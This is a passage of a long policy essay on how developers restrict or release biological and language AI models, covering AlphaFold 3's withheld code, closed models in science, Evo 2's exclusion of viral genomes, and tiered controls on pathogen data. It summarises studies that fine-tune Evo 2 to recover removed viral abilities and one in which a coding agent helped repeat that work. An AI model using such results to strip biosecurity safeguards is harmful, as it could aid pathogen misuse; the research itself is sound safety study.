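Approved recipients get their own copies of the restricted files from the Microsoft study, as they would with model weights. A usage agreement allows IBBIS to hold a recipient responsible for a leak, but nobody can recall the files afterwards. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file, through carelessness, theft or intent, the chance of at least one leak among 50 recipients is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 recipients, it is about 87%.

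A few dozen specialists may be enough to check a study of DNA screening, but far more people want access to a useful model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly, so Meta's vetting no longer controlled who could get them.

A leak of the Microsoft data would also do a different kind of damage from a leak of a protein-design model. The data concern 72 proteins, and the updated screening programs catch most of the altered versions that are likely to work. Each improvement in screening makes a leaked copy of the data less useful. Someone with a leaked model could keep generating new sequences, including ones nobody has tested against the screening, and could fine-tune the model for purposes its developers never considered.

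Vetting is more promising under structured access, because the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw permission later. Biohub, a non-profit research organization that hosts biological models, takes roughly this approach. Users who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences apply through its *Request for Research Access* form, and a review can take up to 30 days. Managing access to the most powerful biological models also makes it harder for users to strip out the safeguards, according to Jaime Yassif of NTI.

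Checking people matters more in biology because their requests are so hard to check. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters on a model's inputs and outputs suit biology poorly, since nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes three levels of vetting, based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Wittmann made a similar point in the podcast, saying "there is no bad protein. It's just a protein," whereas a person can look at a generated picture and see that it is unacceptable.

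Vetting can fail because a person with good credentials can still have bad intentions or have their account stolen. Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests how hard it is for a popular service to check identities. IBBIS has far fewer applicants and can examine each one. It could also adopt Shevlane's idea of running outsiders' programs on its own computers. A company could then learn the detection rate of its new screening software without receiving a file it could leak.

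## AlphaFold 3 and the publication policies of AI companies

In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes molecules take when they bind to one another. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021. The two companies described their method at length but did not release the code or weights. The Microsoft team had restricted its protein data because it considered them hazardous. People gave biosecurity as a reason for Google DeepMind's restriction too, but they also cited profit, since the company had drugs to develop.

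AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Anyone could download its code and weights, and other researchers adapted them to design proteins and predict how proteins fit together. AlphaFold 3 also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs.

### What the AlphaFold 3 paper contained

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two main parts. The first builds a table of how each pair of units in the molecules relates. A unit is an amino acid, a DNA or RNA base, or a single atom of a small molecule. The second scatters the atoms at random and moves them step by step into a plausible structure, much as an image generator turns random dots into a picture. Since each run starts differently, the researchers usually generated 25 structures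 and kept the one with the highest confidence score from the model.

The paper also described how the researchers solved problems in training. Early versions of AlphaFold 3 produced orderly shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The researchers largely fixed this by adding structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold model, which represented such stretches as long, loose loops, to the training data. They also noticed that some abilities peaked early in training and then declined while others were still improving, so they changed how often each kind of example appeared in training. All the scientific data they used came from public sources.

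The supplement gave the algorithms as pseudocode, which describes a program's steps for human readers but cannot be run. Scientists could use the model only through a free website, AlphaFold Server, a form of structured access like GPT-3's. The server allowed only non-commercial work, accepted small molecules only from a fixed list, and at first limited each user to ten predictions a day.

### The open letter and *Nature*'s defence

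Six days after publication, ten scientists complained to the journal in a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote that one of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper without seeing the code, although he had asked for it repeatedly. They argued that ten predictions a day were too few to check the paper's broad claims, and that users could not test a central claim about new drug-like molecules because they could not enter such molecules at all. Turning the pseudocode into a program that performed about as well would take months, they wrote. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought this amount of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website rather than a journal paper. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

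Outsiders could still test part of the model through the website. In 2024 Elofsson used it to make predictions for CASP16, a contest in which teams predict structures that nobody has yet made public. He notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that only the server version was available at the time. The website was therefore enough for a blind test on a limited set of molecules, but not for large-scale work or for testing the claim about new drugs.

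*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish without code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). She said the journal tries to make code available but accepts exceptions and considers many factors, including biosecurity. When it makes an exception, it asks for a substitute, such as pseudocode for the reviewers. An editorial added that journals should work with private companies because they fund most of the world's research, and most of that research never appears in peer-reviewed journals.

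The editorial has a point, since a paper with pseudocode is more useful to science than no paper. Critics replied that *Nature* was holding companies to a lower standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist, told the biotechnology magazine GEN, in its article *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, that the journal expects academics to provide their source code. Neither side's argument explains why Dunbrack could not see the code. Letting him examine it in confidence would have done the companies little harm and answered the most serious complaint. Dunbrack told GEN that he had warned the editors against publishing without code, and that they never showed him the revised paper.

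### Profit and biosecurity as reasons for the restriction

Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for limiting access. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice-president of research, said the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The remark appears in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion article by Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the letter. Johnson found no statement from the company that it was limiting access for biosecurity reasons.

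It was *Nature*'s editor who raised the issue of biosecurity. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told journalists that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risk. That conclusion may have applied only to the website, not to a release of the weights, but it does little to support secrecy.

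Google DeepMind had openly cited safety in an earlier case. In September 2023 it published AlphaMissense, which helps scientists understand rare genetic diseases, and shared the source code but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". According to Undark, the company's responsibility team and an outside biosafety expert assessed that decision.

After more than 500 people signed the letter about AlphaFold 3, the companies said they would release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Later that month, *Nature* published an *Addendum* to the paper with a link to the code. The code is for inference, which means running the finished model, so academics can use AlphaFold 3 but would have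 to write their own program to retrain it.

Anyone can download the code, but researchers must apply for the weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form sets these conditions:

- Only non-commercial organizations, such as universities, charities and government bodies, may use the weights, and Google decides at its sole discretion who gets them.
- Recipients may not pass the weights to anyone outside their organization.
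- Nobody may use the model's predictions for commercial work or to train a similar model.
- Each copy contains an identifier linked to the application, which would help Google trace a leak.

The conditions are good evidence that the motive is commercial. A drug company cannot have the weights, however careful it is, and the ban on training similar models hinders a competitor far more than someone who wants to make a toxin. IBBIS, which holds the Microsoft team's data, was set up to keep out people who might misuse them. Google's identity checks and traceable files might deter some misuse too, but its conditions mainly separate commercial users from non-commercial ones. Google DeepMind last changed the terms on 9 November 2024, according to a reference in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026).

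### The models built from the paper

Several groups built similar models from what the companies had published, so AlphaFold 3 is a good test of how much others can reproduce from a detailed paper. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November, days after academics were first able to apply for AlphaFold 3's weights. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released Protenix in January 2025.

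*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how its team worked. The researchers began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplement. They trained on public structures up to the same cut-off date, September 2021, and added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. They therefore relied on data that others had shared openly as well as on the *Nature* paper.

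Their training run was much smaller. Boltz-1 trained for 68,000 steps with 128 examples in each, and AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps with 256:

68,000 × 128 ≈ 8.7 million examples, against 150,000 × 256 ≈ 38.4 million.

Boltz-1's developers estimate that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing as their model, and they attribute part of the saving to their improvements, such as reordering some of the published operations so that information from one step reached the next sooner. They also found what they considered a theoretical flaw. During training, AlphaFold 3 rotates its prediction to match the true structure before measuring the error, so in principle a model could score perfectly and still fail to generate a sensible structure. They corrected this by realigning the atoms after each step of generation, although the finished Boltz-1 did not depend on the correction.

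Wohlwend and colleagues could not afford to test each change on a full-sized model, so they used smaller ones and expected the results to carry over. Because the AlphaFold 3 paper described a method that worked, they did not have to find one themselves, but improving on it still took trial and error.

The table compares the accuracy of the later models with that of AlphaFold 3.

| Date | Model | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
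|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chai-1 | Lower for antibodies |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1 | Equal, according to its developers, but lower for antibodies in a later test |
| June 2025 | Boltz-2 | Slightly lower for structures, but it also predicts how tightly a drug binds |
| February 2026 | Protenix-v1 | Higher, according to ByteDance |

In FoldBench, a set of tests described in *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 acceptably predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. This lead has commercial value because antibodies are a growing class of medicines. The assessment of Boltz-2 comes from *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, a comparison by outside researchers.

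ByteDance's claim for Protenix-v1 is more specific than most. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that the company matched AlphaFold 3's training cut-off, model size and computation per prediction, so newer data or a larger model should not explain the result. But developers choose which tests to report, so this claim needs independent checking. According to Protenix's documentation, accuracy on difficult antibody targets also keeps rising as users generate hundreds of candidate structures, so a comparison depends on how many structures each model generates.

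Judging by these dates, a capable team needed about six months to rebuild the model from a detailed paper, so Wankowicz and colleagues had been right that it would take months. GPT-3's developers also published their method, yet two years after its training nobody could download a model of that size. The main difference is the amount of computing required. Protenix-v1, which is about the size of AlphaFold 3, has 368 million weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion, or about 475 times as many. This comparison understates the computing AlphaFold 3 needs, because its table of pairs takes a lot of computing to process, but a university group could still afford a smaller version of the training run. AlphaFold 3's training data were also public and already organized, whereas a language-model developer has to collect and clean its own text.

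Withholding AlphaFold 3's weights while publishing the method would have achieved little as a way to keep its abilities from dangerous people after November 2024, because the licence for Boltz-1 lets anyone use that model for any purpose, including commercial work, without applying. The restriction was more successful as a commercial measure. It kept drug companies from using AlphaFold 3 itself, and the early substitutes were worse at antibodies. Isomorphic Labs was also combining AlphaFold 3 with other in-house models that the paper did not describe.

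Isomorphic Labs has disclosed less about its later work. In February 2026 it published a technical report on its Drug Design Engine, claiming more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. The report included scores but omitted most of the method. The company released neither code nor weights, so outsiders had nothing comparable to the 2024 AlphaFold 3 supplement to start from.

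### What AI companies now publish

Google DeepMind has also become slower to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers said the purpose was to protect Google's position against competitors. The company said it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

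OpenAI staff told Shevlane that they had worried about speeding up a dangerous technology when they delayed the GPT-3 paper for months, whereas the Financial Times's sources described this kind of embargo as a commercial head start. In both cases, outside readers see only that a paper appears late. An embargo also applies only to what the company eventually publishes, so it cannot account for results that never appear.

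Google DeepMind also sets different terms for different models. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model for interpreting DNA, let users modify the model and pass it on under certain restrictions. AlphaFold 3's terms forbid users to pass the weights to anyone outside their own organization. Isomorphic Labs' business depends more directly on predicting how drugs bind than on interpreting DNA, which would explain the difference, though this is an inference from the terms.

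More than half of 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion had no qualifying paper, according to a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. Critics objected that the count misses technical reports and released models. This is a serious omission, because a company that releases its weights with a 50-page report gives other researchers more than a company that publishes only a short paper.

The count also doesn't show why a company published nothing. Some start-ups build products on other companies' models and may have little research to report. Others keep their results as trade secrets, and a few might be withholding something dangerous. The study does show that readers can't rely on journals and conferences to learn what the most valuable young AI companies are doing.

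### Weights, recipes and results

When AI companies release something, it is often only part of a project. Many publish a model's weights but not the training recipe. Academics now have roughly this kind of access to AlphaFold 3, along with the paper.

Withholding the recipe mainly protects the developer's know-how from competitors. It does little to prevent misuse, since anyone who wants to misuse the model already has it. Very few models raise the concern that the recipe would help others build a more dangerous successor.

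The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit laboratory that helped build Grover, publishes nearly everything for its OLMo language models, including the weights, training data, training code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Researchers can therefore do studies that academics could not do with GPT-3, such as searching the data for a test question to find out whether the model was trained on the answer, or comparing checkpoints to see when an ability appeared.

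OpenFold is an example from biology of what a training program adds to finished weights. Researchers used it to train a model only on proteins made of coils called alpha helices, and the model could still predict the rough geometry of flat structures called beta sheets. Nobody could have learned this from AlphaFold 2's weights, because its training data included both.

Ai2 can be this open because it is a non-profit and does not depend on selling access to OLMo. The safety drawback, as with all open weights, is that Ai2 cannot control the model after release. A full release also lets people train a modified version from scratch without the developers' safety measures. However, training takes far more computing power than fine-tuning, so the weights alone would be enough for most people who want to misuse the model.

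In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A mathematician can verify such a proof without knowing anything about the model, provided the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and mathematicians must check those by hand.

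The manuscripts give mathematicians results but not the means of producing more. They also omit information scientists would need to judge the model, such as how many problems it attempted, how often it failed, and how much people helped. A few hundred correct proofs could come from a model that nearly always succeeds or from one that tried many thousands of problems and failed on most of them. Readers also can't tell from the manuscripts whether OpenAI withheld the model because it was risky, unfinished or valuable.

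| What a developer releases | Example | What outsiders can check | What withholding the rest protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights without the training recipe | AlphaFold 3 since November 2024, for academics | The model's accuracy and inner workings | Mostly know-how, from competitors |
| Weights, data, training code and checkpoints | OLMo | The same, plus the effects of the data and training | Nothing is left to protect |
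| Results without the model | OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | Each result, if it can be verified separately | Both the know-how and the ability to use or misuse the model |

### Closed models as scientific instruments

Scientists increasingly use models that they cannot download. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for their view that closed models are generally unsuitable for research whose conclusions are about the models themselves. They define a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text through a procedure that outsiders cannot see. By research about the models themselves, they mean research that measures what a model can do, compares it with others or tries to explain its behaviour.

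First, the model may change. A researcher who tests a model in March and publishes in June describes the March version. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on one test of recognizing prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Companies also retire old models, including both GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

A closed product also includes more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, call a calculator or filter the answer. If the product does well at arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or the calculator did the work. A company could fix this by offering access to the model alone, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

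The remaining problem is missing information. For example, the best way to test whether a model understands that a camper without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water is to compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water", even if neither is its first choice. A closed model usually shows only its answer. Asking it to state the probabilities in words doesn't help, because a model has no direct access to them.

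Michaelov and colleagues apply the same standard to impressive test scores. A closed model may well be the best available, but they consider a score that nobody can reproduce a poor reason to choose it. They recommend that reviewers treat unjustified use of a closed model as valid grounds for rejecting a paper.

The best reply is that many scientists use the model as a tool rather than study it, and they check what it produces by other means. A chemist can test a closed model's candidate molecule in the laboratory, and a mathematician can check its proof. If the molecule works or the proof holds, the result is valid even though parts of the model are hidden. Michaelov and colleagues accept this. They also accept closed models as evidence that a task is possible, and in studies of how commercial products affect their users, where a closed product can be the better choice because it is what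 the public uses.

The reply holds only for predictions that someone checks. A biologist who confirms one AlphaFold prediction by experiment no longer needs to trust the model, but one who runs 10,000 predictions and tests the best 20 relies on the model's ranking and needs to know how often it is wrong. Open weights let others repeat that measurement, though it may be misleading if the test cases were in the training data. Outside researchers have found signs of memorization in AlphaFold 3. After they altered the part of a protein where a small molecule binds, the model still tended to put the molecule there.

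Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, measured how scientists use AI models in 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025. They point out that a paper can satisfy every rule on open science by being free to read and making its data and code public, even if nobody can download or rerun its central model. Papers whose authors acknowledged cloud or software credits from technology companies were less likely to use open-weight models. In the Global South, the share of AI-using papers that relied on models available only through an interface rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, the highest of any group of countries.

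These associations may arise because researchers who already wanted a closed model were the ones who applied for credits. But the pattern is also consistent with companies influencing research through the access they give away, as OpenAI did when it chose which academics could use GPT-3 first. A laboratory without its own computers may find a subsidized interface much easier than running an open model, even one that would suit its research better.

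Trišović and Sivaloganathan favour open weights on principle, yet they used OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-mini to sort sentences by how each paper had used a model. They tested it on 300 hand-labelled sentences, and it scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Readers therefore know roughly how far to trust the classification. Once OpenAI retires the model, readers won't be able to repeat the original sorting, though they can still test a replacement on the 300 labelled sentences.

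## Evo 2: open weights with viral data left out of training

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights but worries about one possible use can try to keep the model from learning the relevant ability by leaving data out of training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, did this with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that it built with Nvidia and several universities. Before training, Arc removed the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In February 2025 it released the weights, code and training data, making the release about as complete as Ai2's releases of OLMo.

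### What Evo 2 does and what Arc left out

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. The team trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms.

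Evo 2 was trained without labels describing what any gene does, but scientists can still use it to assess mutations. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a change that the model assigns a very low probability is often damaging. Arc Institute's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), reported over 90% accuracy in separating harmless from possibly disease-causing variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

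Evo 2 can also generate DNA. Researchers fine-tuned it on the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and used it to design new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year. Doctors might one day use such viruses against bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill.

The same abilities would be dangerous if they extended to viruses that cause disease in people. AlphaFold Server does not make predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on another biological model. Google can enforce that rule because it runs the server, but Arc was giving its model away. Arc therefore kept bacteriophages in the training data but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants.

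Shevlane had argued that a developer cannot release a model and withhold its dangerous part, because no separate part corresponds to the harmful uses. Arc tried to separate out the dangerous part earlier, in the training data, where researchers can tell which genomes belong to which viruses. If this worked, Arc could publish everything from the paper to the weights without passing on know-how about human viruses.

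The first results were encouraging. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects. Arc Institute wrote that when its testers tried to generate proteins of disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". These tests covered only the model as Arc released it, not versions that other people might make from it.

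EvolutionaryScale, an American company, took a similar precaution with its protein model ESM3. Its developers, quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), say they trained the openly shared version without sequences unique to viruses or any others from the United States government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's performance on virus-related tests.

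### How much of the ability returned

Anyone can fine-tune Evo 2, and public databases contain many viral genomes, so an outsider could try to add back the viral data Arc left out. Black and colleagues tested how well this works. They collected 122 genomes of harmful human viruses, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version on 110 of them and kept 12 for testing. They also fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages, to separate the effect of the human viruses from the effect of extra training in general.

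One of their measures was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely letters that a prediction leaves open. For DNA, a perfect prediction scores 1 and blind guessing among four letters scores 4. The other measure was how well each copy could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, escape antibodies. None of the copies had trained on that virus. This second score is the chance that the model ranks an escape mutation above one that doesn't help the virus escape, so guessing scores 0.5.

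| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 viruses | Perplexity on the 12 test viruses | Antibody-escape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The copy fine-tuned on human viruses became much better at predicting the genomes it had trained on, but its predictions for new ones were still close to chance. Its advantage over the bacteriophage copy on the 12 test viruses was not statistically significant. The antibody result is better evidence that some general ability had returned, though a specialized tool other researchers had built for the task scored 0.8.

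Black and colleagues may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do. They lacked the computing power to use the model at its full capacity, and the changes they made to run it may have damaged it. They also tested only the model's predictions, not its ability to generate new sequences.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the same version of Evo 2 with a broader set of tests called BioRiskEval. These measure how well the model predicts the genomes of human viruses, the laboratory-measured effects of about 156,000 mutations, and how deadly different influenza strains are to mice.

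For genomes, the result depended on how closely the viruses in the fine-tuning data were related to the test viruses. After a little fine-tuning on other species of the same genus, Evo 2 predicted the held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. It did much worse when Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus and fine-tuned on the rest of the family. Longer training lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family and made no significant difference in another. A developer who removes a single species but keeps its relatives therefore gains little. Arc removed a far larger group, so an outsider would have more data to restore.

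Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's mutation scores and the laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. On the usual statistical assumptions, someone using the model to choose the stronger of two mutations would have been right about 51% of the time before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, compared with 50% by chance.

Fine-tuning brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. By this measure, it undid most of the effect of Arc's exclusion, but there was little ability to recover because ESM 2 was also poor at the task. Wei and colleagues stress that the correlation "remains modest" and that people could not readily exploit it for harm.

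The fine-tuning took the equivalent of a little over a day on one specialized chip, whereas Arc had trained Evo 2 for several months on more than 2,000 such chips.

Wei and colleagues also found signs of virus-related knowledge in Evo 2 without fine-tuning it. They recorded the model's internal activations as it processed each sequence and fitted a simple statistical formula to them. For mutations, this gave a correlation of about 0.16, about the same as with fine-tuning. For how deadly influenza was in mice, the best correlation was 0.46. They concluded that harmful knowledge had probably entered the weights even though viral data was left out of training.

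Their own comparison weakens that conclusion. They repeated the influenza test with Llama, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, and Evo 2's score was 77% higher, so Llama's must have been about 0.26. Since Llama scored more than half as high as Evo 2 without that training, a good part of Evo 2's result may come from the fitting method and from similarities between influenza strains.

### What the testers chose to publish

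Both teams had shown that a safeguard was weak, but they made opposite decisions about publishing the details. Black and colleagues withheld their code and part of their method, offering the code on reasonable request. Wei and colleagues published theirs, arguing that the data and programs they had used were already public, so their study gave people no new capabilities. The Microsoft team had applied the same test of marginal risk to its protein data.

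Leaving viral data out of Evo 2's training seems to have achieved little. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that in March 2026 an engineer with no background in biology used an AI coding agent to repeat much of the withheld work in a weekend. They shared a draft with AI companies and government institutes, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days, as computer security researchers do.

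Righetti and colleagues published because they thought a fine-tuned Evo 2 posed little risk. Other public models already do better on some of the worrying tasks. They worry about later models, because Arc's precaution relied partly on fine-tuning being difficult, and coding agents are making it easier. They recommend that developers of powerful biological models add other safeguards, particularly checks on who uses them.

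### Why filtering held up better in language models

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested the same precaution in language models. The researchers filtered hazardous material out of the training text, then fine-tuned the models to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models appeared to withstand more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried against comparable safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues called this comparison rough because those studies had used different models, data and settings. Wei and colleagues agree that filtering has worked better in language models than safeguards added after training.

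The difference may come from what each model has to relearn. Much of the hazardous knowledge in text consists of separate facts, so learning some does not supply the others. Viral genomes have more in common, because related viruses resemble one another. All viruses also rely on the genetic machinery of the cells they infect, which Evo 2 had already learned about from other organisms. It can therefore learn patterns that apply to many viruses from only a few genomes. Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Evo 2 recovered quickly among close relatives and slowly among distant ones.

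The studies also used different standards of success. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model had regained knowledge of hazardous biology, whereas the DNA studies looked for any improvement from near-chance performance. If the standard had been to match the best specialized tool, the results of Black and colleagues would have counted in favour of filtering.

A fairer test would train the same DNA model twice, with and without the viral genomes, and measure how much of the gap between the two fine-tuning closes. ESM 2 is a rough substitute for the unfiltered version, because it differs from Evo 2 in much more than its treatment of viruses. Filtering is limited even in language models, because a user can supply a missing fact in the prompt.

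### The cost to virus research, and developers who do not filter

Leaving out viral data also makes a model less useful for protecting people. Black and colleagues acknowledge that it could hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during a pandemic. Because Arc excluded the viruses of all eukaryotes, Evo 2 is also less useful to scientists who study viral diseases of crops and farm animals. These scientists can fine-tune Evo 2 on the viruses they study, but attackers can do the same, and Arc can't make fine-tuning easier for the scientists alone.

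The exclusion had little effect on most other biologists. Arc Institute counted more than 100,000 downloads of the models in the first year. Researchers used Evo 2 for projects that did not depend on human viruses, such as estimating the risk of Alzheimer's disease from people's genes, studying the genetics of farm animals, and modeling how DNA folds inside a cell. For the DNA folding project, one group distilled Evo 2 into a much smaller model, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

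Other developers do not have to follow Arc's example. The developers of Protein Set Transformer trained it on viruses and judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect people. They may well be right about their own model. But if someone released the weights of a more capable model trained on the same viruses, people could download it regardless of what Arc left out of Evo 2.

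OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-2, but a developer gives up less by filtering training data than by withholding a model, because it still gets the credit and most of the usefulness of an open release. Even so, developers of biological models rarely do any safety work. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test such models for biosecurity risks before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers did so for fewer than 2.5% of them.

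*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. The software's documentation page, *Evo 2*, lists a later version with 20 billion weights that performs about as well as the largest one and runs twice as fast. Arc expects to need further safety work as such models improve. The weak results after fine-tuning are reassuring about Evo 2 itself, but a stronger model might regain more viral capability from the same data.

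### Controlling the data instead of the weights

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues, including several researchers from the fine-tuning study, proposed that governments control a small class of hazardous data before AI developers can get it. They argue that computing power and programming skill are becoming easy to obtain, while new biological data still take money, laboratories and expertise to produce.

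Producing the data for a model can cost far more than training it, as it did for AlphaFold 2. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern chips. The public collection of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. An attacker can fine-tune a model on any data they can download, but not on measurements a laboratory has kept secure.

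The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users whose identity has official accreditation |
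| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

The upper levels mostly concern experiments that link a change in a virus to its effects. Bloomfield and colleagues think a genome alone reveals less, because so much else in a cell or an animal influences how a virus behaves.

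In the secure environments, approved researchers would send their programs to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already work with patient records this way. The scheme for the Microsoft team's protein data is looser, since it gives approved applicants their own copies. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the secure environment, so the proposal would control some weights as well as data.

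For other models, this approach moves the main decision from the developer releasing the weights to the scientist planning an experiment. The scientist would classify the data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this could make open models easier to accept, because a developer has less reason to worry about fine-tuning if the data that would make the model dangerous are secure.

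They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to both private companies and government-funded scientists. To address the objection about vaccine research, the proposal would guarantee scientists deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and would end the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. These protections would help avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

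A more serious objection is that the relevant data may already be public. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have stopped either team from fine-tuning Evo 2. It will help most if future experiments reveal much more than existing genomes do. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and reproduce, and that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough that way. Righetti and colleagues think a shortage of data probably holds back the most dangerous abilities, but they are uncertain. They add that AI agents might assemble new datasets from results scattered across published papers.

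The scheme would also need other countries to join, because a dataset restricted in one country could be published openly in another. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

More than 100 researchers at a 2025 meeting, held 50 years after the Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering, endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. When Righetti and colleagues recommended the levels later in 2026, they still described them as a proposal for policymakers to develop. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that, if Congress is slow to act, the NIH should write the first version itself, as it did with safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s.

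## gpt-oss and Kimi K3: open weights of general language models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Like Arc with Evo 2, OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. It also assumed that someone would try to restore the dangerous abilities, so its own staff tried to restore them before the release.

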